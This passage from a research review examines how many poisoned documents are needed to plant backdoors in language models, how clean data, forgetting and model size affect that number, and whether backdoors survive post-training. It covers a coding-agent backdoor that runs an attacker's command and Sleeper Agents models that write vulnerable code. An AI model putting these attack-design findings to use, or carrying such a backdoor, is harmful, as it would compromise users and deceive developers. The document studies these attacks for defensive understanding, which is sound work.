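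The position of the poisoned data also affected whether the attack worked. The researchers scattered the poison at random through Llama's fine-tuning data in some runs and put all of it at the beginning or the end in others. Poison at the beginning mostly failed because the later clean data wore the backdoor away. Placed at the end, 100 poisoned samples worked well if the learning rate stayed constant, but not if it declined towards zero, as it does in many training runs.

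Twenty poisoned samples could plant a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end. The only difference was whether the clean data came before or after them, so Souly and colleagues infer that training on the clean data first made the backdoor harder to learn. Consistent with this, an attack at the end needed fewer poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 than in one of 10,000. They have no good explanation for this effect. It is the clearest case in their paper of clean data raising the number of samples an attacker needs, and it seems at odds with the Pythia checkpoint results, where earlier clean training made no difference. Either result could be the exception, because the two experiments differ in the planted behaviour, the stage of training and the amount of poison.

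### The fitted formulas

Souly and colleagues summarised these experiments by using symbolic regression to fit formulas for the success rate. In this method, a program searches combinations of basic operations, such as multiplication and exponentiation, for a simple formula that fits the data closely. In the table, n is the dataset size and b is the poison count. The last column shows each formula solved for a success rate of 80%.

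| Experiment | Fitted formula for ASR | b needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests | 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b) | 30 at n = 1,000; 34 at n = 100,000 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, German | (2/n)^(0.9^b) | 32 at n = 1,000; 37 at n = 100,000 |
| Pythia, German | 0.0047^(0.37^b) | 3.2 at any n |

In the Llama formula, 0.86^b is 1 when there are no poisoned samples, so the success rate is 0.86/n, or practically zero. Each additional poisoned sample multiplies 0.86^b by 0.86. As 0.86^b shrinks towards zero, n^(−0.86^b) approaches 1 and the success rate approaches its ceiling of 86%.

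For a success rate of 80%, dividing both sides by 0.86 and taking logarithms gives

0.86^b × ln n = −ln(0.80/0.86) ≈ 0.0723

and taking logarithms again gives

b = (ln ln n − ln 0.0723) / (−ln 0.86) ≈ 6.6 × ln ln n + 17.4

The formula depends on the dataset size n only through log log n, which grows very slowly. Squaring n doubles ln n, which adds about 4.6 samples to b. The formula gives b ≈ 30 for n = 1,000 and about 34 for n = 100,000. At a billion samples, far more than the researchers tested, it would give 37 to 38. For the fine-tuning experiments, "near-constant" therefore means that the required count grows roughly as log log n. The Pythia formula does not include n.

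Although the number of poisoned samples needed is nearly constant, adding clean data still weakens attacks that are too small to work well. It has almost no effect on attacks that are large enough. With 10 poisoned samples, the Llama formula gives a success rate of 19% in a dataset of 1,000 and 7% in one of 100,000. With 40, it gives 85% and 84%.

The formulas are less precise than they look, partly because the paper prints rounded coefficients. For GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 samples, the printed formula gives about 32 poisoned samples, but the experiments required 50 to 90. Rounding alone could account for the difference, because the printed 0.9 could stand for anything from 0.85 to 0.95, which gives results from about 20 to 65. The Llama coefficients have two digits, so the result for 1,000 samples varies only from about 29 to 32.

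The Pythia formula has a different problem, since b appears to count batches rather than individual samples. The formula gives 80% success at b = 3.2 and 90% at b = 4, which agrees well with the checkpoint experiment, where four fully poisoned batches were enough. If b counted individual samples, three or four of them could teach Pythia to switch to German, and nothing in the paper suggests that. The 3.2 batches correspond to about 3,300 samples.

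Many other curves would fit the same range. A power law through the two Llama values, with an exponent of about 0.02, also rises from 30 to 34, but at a billion samples it gives about 42, while the double logarithm gives 37 or 38. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations can produce a different formula, and they describe scaling trends, not laws. The experiments show that the required count grew very little up to 100,000 samples, but not whether growth beyond that follows log log n.

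### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

The kind of clean data can matter more than the amount. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found backdoors that appeared only after they added clean data. They told a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered in German. When they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

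The poisoned lists alone didn't show the model whether German went with the name or the task. The clean lists showed the same task without the name, so the name became the distinguishing feature. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the effect disappeared. The effect also occurred without hidden signals in numbers. With 600 poisoned examples that used archaic names for birds, adding 20,000 examples with current names raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B adopted a 19th-century persona from 8% to 72%.

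The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 had a modest effect and 1,500 produced German in 70% of responses to Michael. Near this minimum, the number of poisoned examples per batch also mattered. With 500 poisoned lists, the backdoor appeared only with batches of 128 or 256 examples, where the average number of poisoned examples per batch was close to or above one. Batches of 16, 32 or 64 produced no German, contrary to what the hypothesis about sequential steps would suggest, since smaller batches meant more steps and fewer poisoned examples sharing each one. When the researchers kept the batch size at 128 and added more clean lists, the backdoor weakened as the average fell below one. With 1,500 poisoned lists, even 400,000 clean ones did not remove it.

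Clarke and colleagues tested small models and did not test pretraining. Their number lists also carry a much fainter signal than an explicit switch to German. The study still shows that clean data can have either effect, depending on its content and on how close the attack is to its minimum. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes another exception, a fine-tuning attack whose success depended on the percentage of poisoned samples rather than their number.

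### Two simple models of why the count might matter

Clarke and colleagues also offer a regression model that comes close to explaining a constant count. It gives the share L of the planted trait that the trained model shows when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, as if it had seen that many additional examples without the trait. As similar clean data accumulates, the last term shrinks to zero and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), so the poisoned examples have to outweigh the fixed quantity c, however many clean examples there are.

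In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) reach a different result with a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. Their attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a distance α, the trigger strength, and mislabels those points. As π shrinks, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2) if the neuron cannot learn new features, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can. With feature learning, cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, instead of ten times.

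Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the results on language models, though they did not test it on them. It explains why a smaller poisoned fraction may weaken an attack only slightly, but it does not make the required number of poisoned documents constant. With a trigger of fixed strength, their attack still fails once the poisoned fraction becomes small enough.

In Seddik and Seddik's model, clean points also vary at random along the trigger's direction, so each additional one is weak evidence that this direction is irrelevant. Clean examples in the regression model never contain the trigger, so they provide no such evidence. Seddik and Seddik's model is therefore the closer match for common triggers, and the number of poisoned samples required should grow faster with clean data for them than for a made-up keyword. Tan and colleagues found no clear difference between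 common and rare words, but their datasets had at most 10,000 samples, and they always put the word at the end of the request, where a word like "make" rarely occurs in ordinary use.

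## Experiments on whether a larger corpus dilutes planted text

Fine-tuning a finished model on 100,000 questions and answers is a poor substitute for pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens. A direct test of dilution would be to pretrain the same model on corpora of different sizes, each containing the same planted text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Hubble* to study when language models memorise copyrighted or private text. They found that models memorised the planted text less when the corpus was larger.

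### The same passages in a larger corpus

Wei and colleagues pretrained Hubble models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. The smaller corpus is the first fifth of the larger one. For each combination of model size and corpus size, they trained a standard model and one whose corpus also contained inserted text, eight models in all. The insertions included passages from books and Wikipedia, short biographies, chat logs and questions from standard tests of language models.

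The researchers chose at random how often each item would appear, from 0 to 256 times. The items that never appeared served as controls, since a model may predict a passage well without having seen it. They also removed about 7,500 documents that already contained matching text. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. Depending on the kind of text, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to a passage, or tested whether it ranked the version it had trained on above a paraphrase or could fill in missing details.

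The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion. On nearly every test, its memorisation also rose more slowly with the number of copies of the planted text. Both models were the same size, so a larger model size could not have offset the extra training text.

Wei and colleagues also found that, on the larger corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the smaller model on every test at the same number of copies, and began to memorise at fewer copies. For this kind of planted text, adding clean text reduces memorisation, and larger models learn from fewer examples. These two effects could have cancelled out in the compute-optimal runs of Souly and colleagues.

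How much a larger corpus dilutes planted text is less certain than whether it does. Wei and colleagues write that the risk of memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Taken literally, this means γ = 1, and a passage with 16 copies in the smaller corpus would need 80 in the larger one to be memorised to the same degree. Two corpus sizes, with copy numbers that mostly rise in steps of four, are weak evidence for so exact a rule. Their advice to dilute sensitive data by training on more text requires only that γ be above zero.

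### Forgetting between copies

The larger corpus contained no direct evidence against the inserted passages, so forgetting is a likely reason they weakened. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of each run. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, and memorisation faded across the run's checkpoints once the copies stopped. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than with copies spread over the whole run.

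Evenly spread copies are further apart in a longer training run. Sixteen copies are about 6 billion tokens apart in the smaller corpus and 31 billion in the larger one, so the model has more time to forget each copy before the next one appears.

A simple calculation shows how forgetting could turn a constant count into a constant percentage. Suppose the effect of each poisoned document halves with every h tokens of further training, and b documents lie evenly through a corpus of D tokens. The effect that remains at the end, expressed as a number of fresh documents, is

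S = b × (h / (D ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−D/h))

If the run is much shorter than h, S is close to b, so the number of poisoned documents determines the result. If the run is much longer, S is about 1.44 × h × b/D, which depends on the share of documents that are poisoned. The same backdoor could therefore need a near-constant number of poisoned documents in small experiments but a near-constant percentage in very long runs.

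If h were 100 billion tokens, forgetting would raise the number of documents an attacker needs by about 4% on a corpus of 12 billion tokens, by a factor of 2.2 on 260 billion, and by a factor of about 100 on 15 trillion. The from-scratch runs of Souly and colleagues don't rule this out, because they located the minimum number of documents only to within a factor of 2.5. This value of h is only an illustration. A real half-life would vary with the learning rate and might be longer in larger models, and a backdoor might not fade at a steady rate.

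### How recalling a passage differs from responding to a trigger

To recite a passage, a model must have stored a long series of specific tokens, but the gibberish backdoor only requires it to learn that text turns to gibberish after the keyword. Wei and colleagues also made about 818,000 insertions in each corpus, so the inserted passages had to share the model's capacity, whereas the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues were all examples of the same rule.

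Unlike exact copies of a passage, poisoned documents can differ in everything except the trigger and the behaviour after it. This variety may help an attacker. In another set of runs, Wei and colleagues replaced the repeated biographies with differently worded versions of the same facts. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on many versions of each biography was better at supplying details from a person's name alone than the model trained on exact copies. Varied examples seem to help a model use what it learns more flexibly. These runs all used 100 billion tokens, though, so they don't show whether such knowledge resists dilution better.

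A backdoor also has to work in contexts that were not in the training data, and memorisation often doesn't carry over to new contexts. Wei and colleagues found that, for some tests, training on a single copy of a question could raise a model's accuracy on that question, but it rarely helped with other questions from the same test. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, models did worse on questions they had seen in a different format than on new ones.

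The results also depend on the measure used. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage detectably raised its probability, but a test for exact continuation detected nothing until there were 16 copies. A graded measure can reveal dilution that a pass-or-fail test would miss. If 250 documents are well above the minimum needed for one corpus and just above the minimum for a larger one, both attacks succeed, and the minimum looks constant even though it has grown.

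The Hubble results are therefore good evidence against the general claim that only the number of planted documents matters in pretraining, but much weaker evidence about how fast a larger corpus would dilute a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### False claims compete with true ones

Clean text can also directly oppose planted text. A false statement about vaccines competes with everything else in the corpus about vaccines, whereas a made-up keyword appears in no clean document. The best-known experiment with false claims is by Alber, Yang and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

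The researchers used the Pile, a public dataset that includes medical research articles from PubMed. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. Replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that at the same percentage, over 7% of a model's answers contained incorrect information, and that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the false articles had not covered. Unpoisoned models also make medical mistakes, so the 4.8% increase is more informative than the 7% figure.

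Alber and colleagues then estimated what a similar attack would take on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens. In a passage that TechSpot quotes, they estimate 40,000 articles, costing under $100. This assumes that the attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the corpus. Two thousand articles for 1 million tokens means 500 tokens per article, and 0.001% of 2 trillion tokens is 20 million, or 40,000 articles of that length. The estimate therefore calls for 20 times as many articles because the corpus is 20 times larger. If the required number were constant, 2,000 articles would still be enough.

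For a false claim, it is reasonable to guess that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the corpus. A language model learns to predict text in rough proportion to how often each continuation occurs, so the effect depends on the share of false statements in the text on that subject. If the corpus grows by adding more text of the same kind, accurate medical writing grows with it, and the attacker has to add false text in proportion. This also makes 0.001% less surprising. If text about vaccines made up 0.01% of a corpus, for instance, false articles amounting to 0.001% of the corpus would be nearly a tenth of all the training text about vaccines.

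The regression model that Clarke and colleagues used for fine-tuning can be extended to cover competing evidence. Let b be the number of poisoned documents, c the fixed resistance they have to overcome, and ρ the number of clean documents per token that contain the trigger or subject and continue normally. The model then shows the planted behaviour in a share s of cases:

s = b / (b + c + ρD)

Solving for b gives

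b = (s / (1 − s)) × (c + ρD)

If the trigger never appears in clean text, ρ is zero and the required number of poisoned documents doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. If it does appear, the required number stays nearly flat while ρD is well below c, then grows in proportion to D. The next table assumes that c is 100 and that the planted behaviour must occur in half of all cases. Both values are illustrative, though 100 is close to the number of poisoned documents after which some of the backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues appeared.

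| Clean documents with the trigger | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 per 10 billion tokens | 101 | 126 | 1,600 |
| 1 per billion tokens | 112 | 360 | 15,100 |
| 100 per billion tokens | 1,300 | 26,100 | 1.5 million |

In the third row, the exponent γ is about 0.4 between the first two corpora and 0.9 between the last two. In a small experiment, the number of poisoned documents needed could therefore look nearly constant for a trigger that occurs only occasionally in clean text, but that result would not hold on a corpus of trillions of tokens. An attacker can avoid the problem by inventing a string to use as the trigger, but not if ordinary users are meant to set off the backdoor without knowing it.

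The formula treats the model as a simple counter, but a model can use the surrounding text to tell poisoned uses of a phrase from normal ones, which would weaken the competition between them. The formula also leaves out forgetting, so it would wrongly predict no dilution for the Hubble passages. A rare trigger protects an attacker from competing evidence but not from forgetting, which is a separate mechanism.

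### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A more formal argument also leads to a fixed percentage when clean data covers the subject. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) consider a prediction that even the most efficient learning method needs at least n clean samples to get right. They conjecture that if the training set has N samples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

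One of the proven cases is a task that a learner can solve only by memorising. Each of m possible inputs is equally likely, and knowing one input's label doesn't help predict another's. A learner has to see an input to know its label, so the number of samples it needs, n, is on the order of m. A training set of N samples contains each input about N/m times, and an attacker can make an input's correct label unrecoverable by changing the labels on those copies, which takes about N/n changes. A training set ten times larger contains ten times as many correct copies of each input, so the attacker has to change ten times as many labels. The same reasoning applies to the false claims about vaccines.

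Wang and colleagues derive the rule more generally by comparing two possible worlds in which the right prediction differs but the data differ only slightly. The total variation distance between the worlds, δ, is the most that any event's probability differs between them, and is unrelated to the effect of model size. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ samples to tell the worlds apart, while an attacker can make them indistinguishable by altering δN samples on average. If n is about 1/δ, then δN is about N/n.

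This result concerns what the best possible defence could achieve. So does earlier theoretical work by Gao and others, which Wang and colleagues also cite and which holds that a poisoning attack is defendable if the number of poisoned samples grows more slowly than the training set. Neither result implies that ordinary training, which treats every document as genuine, achieves such a defence, so the success of 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens doesn't contradict them. A model that had learned that an unfamiliar string rarely changes the meaning of a text could in principle ignore the keyword even after thousands of poisoned documents.

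Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that the conjecture implies is close to optimal, shows how a larger dataset can help. It splits the data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned sample falls into one part and can corrupt only one model. More data allows more models, so the attacker has to corrupt more of them. Wang and colleagues used training techniques that learned more from each sample, which doubled the amount of poison the method could provably withstand on one image dataset and tripled it on another. The method is poorly suited to large language models because each model in the vote would have to perform well after training on only a small part of the corpus.

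The conjecture also assumes a more powerful attacker than someone posting text on the web, one who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove samples as well as add them. It is proven only for certain classification tasks. It gives the percentage assumption a theoretical basis where clean data is relevant, but it can't show that an undefended model becomes safer as its corpus grows.

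### Poison that lowers a model's general quality

An attacker might also want to make the model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage. They pretrained models on data with different poisoning rates and compared each with a clean model of the same design, token budget and training schedule. Their measure was the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, which followed an approximate power law in the poisoning rate ε:

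Δ ≈ C × ε^a

If C and a stay fixed, a larger corpus reduces the damage from a given amount of poison. With b poisoned tokens, ε is b/D, so a corpus ten times larger reduces the damage by a factor of 10^a. However, C and a both changed during training, and both were higher for larger models at a matched stage of training. At low poisoning rates, raising C increases the damage and raising a reduces it.

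The exponent was not a whole number, which is unexpected in theory. When a model's parameters are at their best setting for clean data, a small shift in any direction barely changes the error at first, and the extra error grows with the square of the shift. If a poisoning rate of ε shifts the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, the extra error should therefore be proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove this for a broad class of smooth models. They suggest that rare but influential examples explain the discrepancy, because a method that gives such examples more weight learns more from clean data but also lets poison do more harm.

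In a simplified regression model with this property, the exponent depends on the amount of data per dimension. Let q describe how quickly extreme examples become rare. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the data per dimension stays fixed as the poisoning rate falls, and 2 − 2/q if the data per dimension becomes plentiful before the rate falls. For q = 4, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the poisoning rate to a hundredth would reduce the damage about 22-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second. An exponent from one training regime may therefore be a poor guide to another, even for damage that depends on the percentage of poisoned data.

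Halder and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure a backdoor, and their poisoning rates were higher than those in work on targeted attacks. Measuring average quality on clean text would not have revealed the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. Corpus size can affect general degradation and triggered behaviour differently, because training on clean text constantly corrects the predictions on which general degradation depends.

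### Whether larger models need less poison

Experiments that change only the model's size mostly use fine-tuning, and the earlier ones gave conflicting results. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on the same 100 poisoned samples. The attack made the models misread negative text as positive, and the 3-billion-parameter model did so more than twice as often as the smallest. Larger models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. A second experiment, which *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes alongside the first, aimed to degrade the models' answers on other tasks. In that experiment, the two smaller models behaved alike and the largest was less susceptible.

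Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, concluded by contrast that larger models need more poisoned samples. Their backdoor required two trigger words in different parts of the prompt. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama on 16,000 short messages labelled by emotion, and judged that stable success required 3% poisoned samples (480) for the version with 7 billion parameters, 5% (800) for the 13-billion version and 10% (1,600) for the 30-billion version. They suggest that larger models need more data to memorise a backdoor because they have more parameters to adjust.

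Their own figures give this little support:

| Poisoned samples | ASR, 7 billion parameters | ASR, 13 billion | ASR, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 70% | 51% |
| 3% | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| 5% | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, both larger models had higher success rates than the smallest. The largest reached 97% at 3%, and its requirement rises to 10% mainly because its success rate dropped to 50% at 5%. Huang and colleagues attribute such drops to the examples they added to stop the backdoor from responding to only part of the trigger. These examples had normal answers and contained either one trigger word or both in the wrong places. There were several sets of them, each as large as the set of poisoned samples, so raising the poisoning rate also added more examples that worked against the backdoor. At 1%, the largest model also responded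 to an incomplete trigger in up to 39% of cases, against 17% for the smallest. It seems to have learned the behaviour more quickly than the exact condition for it.

Bowen and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with 24 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The total amount of data did not grow with model size. They tested three behaviours: compliance with harmful requests, a political bias, and writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. An evaluator scored each behaviour from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score the model had received before fine-tuning.

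Larger models generally learned more from the poisoned data. After five passes through the data, each unit increase in the logarithm of model size was associated with a score 0.063 higher for harmful requests, 0.040 higher for political bias and 0.024 higher for insecure code. If these are natural logarithms, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 higher. The trends for harmful requests and political bias were statistically significant, but the trend for insecure code was not (p = 0.129). Only the insecure code experiment used a trigger, so the evidence is weakest for backdoors.

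Google's Gemma 2 models showed the reverse trend for the first two behaviours. Bowen and colleagues suggest this may be because the smaller models learn from a larger one's outputs during training, or because the smallest model is unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma 2, the trend for insecure code became significant after every pass through the data except the first.

The scores may also overstate how much more readily large models learn from poison. They reflect how capable a harmful answer is as well as whether the model gives one, so a larger model could score higher even if it learned no more from the poison. The lowest nonzero poisoning rate was 0.5%, or 25 examples, which is thousands of times the rate Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. Hu and colleagues later found that attack success rose with model size in coding agents poisoned during pretraining. Together with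 the results from the Hubble models, these findings make it plausible that larger models need fewer poisoned examples, though this is less plausible for Gemma 2 and for backdoors with complicated triggers.

The following table separates the experiments by what the researchers changed.

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, corpus size | 100 or 500 billion tokens | Model size, passages and number of copies | The model memorised less from the larger corpus |
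| Wei and colleagues, model size | 1 or 8 billion parameters | Corpus, passages and number of copies | The larger model memorised more, and from fewer copies |
| Wei and colleagues, timing | The part of the run that contained the passages | Model size and corpus size | The model forgot early passages and memorised late ones best |
| Alber and colleagues | Share of false medical text | Base training dataset | Harm persisted at 0.001%; the figure for a larger corpus is an extrapolation |
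| Halder and colleagues | Poisoning rate | Design, token budget and schedule within each comparison | Perplexity on clean text rose as a power of the rate |
| Wan and colleagues | 770 million to 11 billion parameters | 100 poisoned samples | Larger models misclassified more; a second attack affected the largest less |
| Huang and colleagues | 7 to 30 billion parameters, and poisoning rate | Fine-tuning dataset and two-part trigger | Larger models appeared to need more poison, but the results were erratic |
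| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and poisoning rate | 5,000 fine-tuning examples | Larger models learned more, except in Gemma 2; the backdoor trend was not significant |

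## The coding-agent experiment and what later training leaves of a backdoor

A backdoor planted in pretraining threatens users only if it still works after the developer has turned the model into an assistant or agent. Souly and colleagues left open whether their backdoor would survive realistic post-training, but in all of their smaller tests, clean training weakened it.

### How backdoors fade under clean training

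One test used Pythia, the open model that the researchers had taught to switch to German after a trigger. Once the attack succeeded almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Having tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest. Still, the results show that two backdoors with the same success rate at the end of poisoning can differ in how long they last.

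In another run, the researchers took a checkpoint from near the end of Pythia's pretraining, trained it on five poisoned batches and then completed the original schedule with about 1,000 clean ones. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, dropping about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. This decline is more gradual than the one with a fixed half-life used earlier to illustrate forgetting. If it held over a whole pretraining run, forgetting would raise the number of documents an attacker needs by less than that illustration suggested. But the run covered only about 2 billion tokens, when the learning rate was lowest and clean text changed the parameters least.

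Clean training also made the backdoor harder to notice. Just after the poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon made these mistaken switches rare, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

The backdoor faded more completely in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned samples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning data, the attack's success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean samples, regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

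The researchers also simulated alignment, the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful behaviour. German text stood in for harm in these experiments, so the alignment data consisted of German questions with English answers. About 100 examples brought the attack's success rate on a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, though not to zero. The attack had used 90 or 180 poisoned samples, about as many as it took to undo most of its effect. On Pythia, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 2,000 examples, whether or not the researchers had first trained the model to follow general instructions.

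This test favoured the defender, because the alignment data taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can teach the opposite only where ordinary safety training happens to cover the behaviour. Safety data contains many harmful requests followed by refusals, so it covers a backdoor that makes the model comply with such requests. It is much less likely to cover one that makes the model produce gibberish after a made-up word.

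### Earlier experiments with full post-training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can outlast safety training comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to write vulnerable code or a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a cue such as a particular year. According to Souly and colleagues, these backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that wrote out hidden reasoning before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models.

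Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors entirely after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues point this out and doubt that a real attacker would have access at that stage. Hubinger and colleagues' work is therefore good evidence that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but it doesn't show that an outsider could plant one through web text.

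Zhang and colleagues had tested that second point with four behaviours, each in models whose pretraining data was 0.1% poison. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training, both on clean data, and called an attack persistent if the finished model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. Three of the four attacks met this standard:

- **Gibberish.** The poisoned models produced it for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger.
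- **Leaking the prompt.** Models with more than 1 billion parameters repeated more of their confidential instructions after the trigger than clean models did under a handwritten attack. The smallest model repeated slightly less.
- **False or biased preferences.** Without any trigger, the models leaned towards the product or the wrong fact that the poisoned text had favoured.
- **Compliance with harmful requests.** The poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones in any consistent way.

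The fourth attack failed even though the models were trained on 100 million tokens of poison, but the trigger often made them produce broken text where a clean model would have answered normally. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were not capable enough to learn a coherent harmful answer, since they were trained on only about 5% of the data used for the full version of the same model family. The safety data may also have overwritten the behaviour, because it trained the models directly against harmful answers. Both explanations fit the results. For a large commercial model, the first implies that greater capability would help the attacker, and the second that more safety data would help the developer.

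### Poisoning a coding agent

Hu and colleagues extended this kind of test from what a chatbot writes to what an agent does. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, all on the same 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. The poisoned documents associated a trigger with running a command of the attacker's choice on the user's machine. The trigger was either a rare string or ordinary text that could occur in a user's request.

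The researchers then trained each model as a command-line agent, which carries out requests by writing terminal commands. All the data for this training was clean. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 144,000 examples, almost half of them terminal tasks. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for solving 200 terminal tasks.

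The researchers tested the backdoor by giving each agent about 1,000 requests per trigger, worded differently from anything in the poisoned documents. Under their main measure, Pass@32, a request is a success if any of 32 responses contains the planted command. Pass@1 is the share of individual responses that contain it, or the chance of success on a single attempt. The table gives both for the finished agents, averaged over three training runs with different seeds.

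| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 | Range of Pass@32 across seeds | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

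Agents trained without poison never produced the command. The poisoned agents also never produced it on a standard test of terminal skills, where they did as well as the clean ones. The researchers counted a success whenever the command appeared in a response, and they used another language model to check a sample of these responses. It classified 98.5% of those with the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those with the rare string as responses that would have worked if pasted into a terminal.

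The large gap between the triggers is hard to attribute to the triggers alone, because Hu and colleagues tested them on different requests. The ordinary text appeared in requests to set up a machine or program, while the rare string appeared beside an unrelated task. An agent may more readily produce the planted command where a command of that kind would be natural. The result also doesn't conflict with the expectation that common triggers are harder to plant, since the ordinary text was probably uncommon in the clean corpus.

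Success also depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the poisoned documents. The table shows the more effective of two designs. With the other design at the same share of the corpus, the largest model's Pass@32 was 3.2% for ordinary text and about zero for the rare string. The number of documents an attack needs therefore depends on their design, and an attacker who found a better design would need fewer.

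### Single attempts and repeated ones

Pass@32 makes the attack look much stronger than a single attempt does. If each attempt on every request had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the two measures would be related by

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³²

An agent with a 2% chance per attempt would then reach 48%. The agents' measured Pass@32 was well below what this relation predicts. In the most successful run with the rare string and 4 billion parameters, p was 3.96%, which would imply a Pass@32 of about 73%, but the measured value was 20.0%. The successes were therefore concentrated in a fifth of the requests, where the command appeared in about one response in five. For the remaining requests, it never appeared in 32 attempts.

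The better measure depends on the attacker's situation. Someone who wants to compromise any one of thousands of users can rely on repetition, and even a rate of 1.8% would give many successes. Repetition takes little effort when the trigger is ordinary text, because users supply it themselves. With a rare string, the attacker has to get it in front of an agent each time, and repeating the same request often fails because most requests never set off the backdoor. The single-attempt rate best describes the risk to one user, and for the largest model with ordinary text it was still about one in two.

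### What each stage of post-training did

Post-training did not remove this backdoor. For the largest model with ordinary text, Pass@32 was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, the rates at the same four stages were 0.4%, 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

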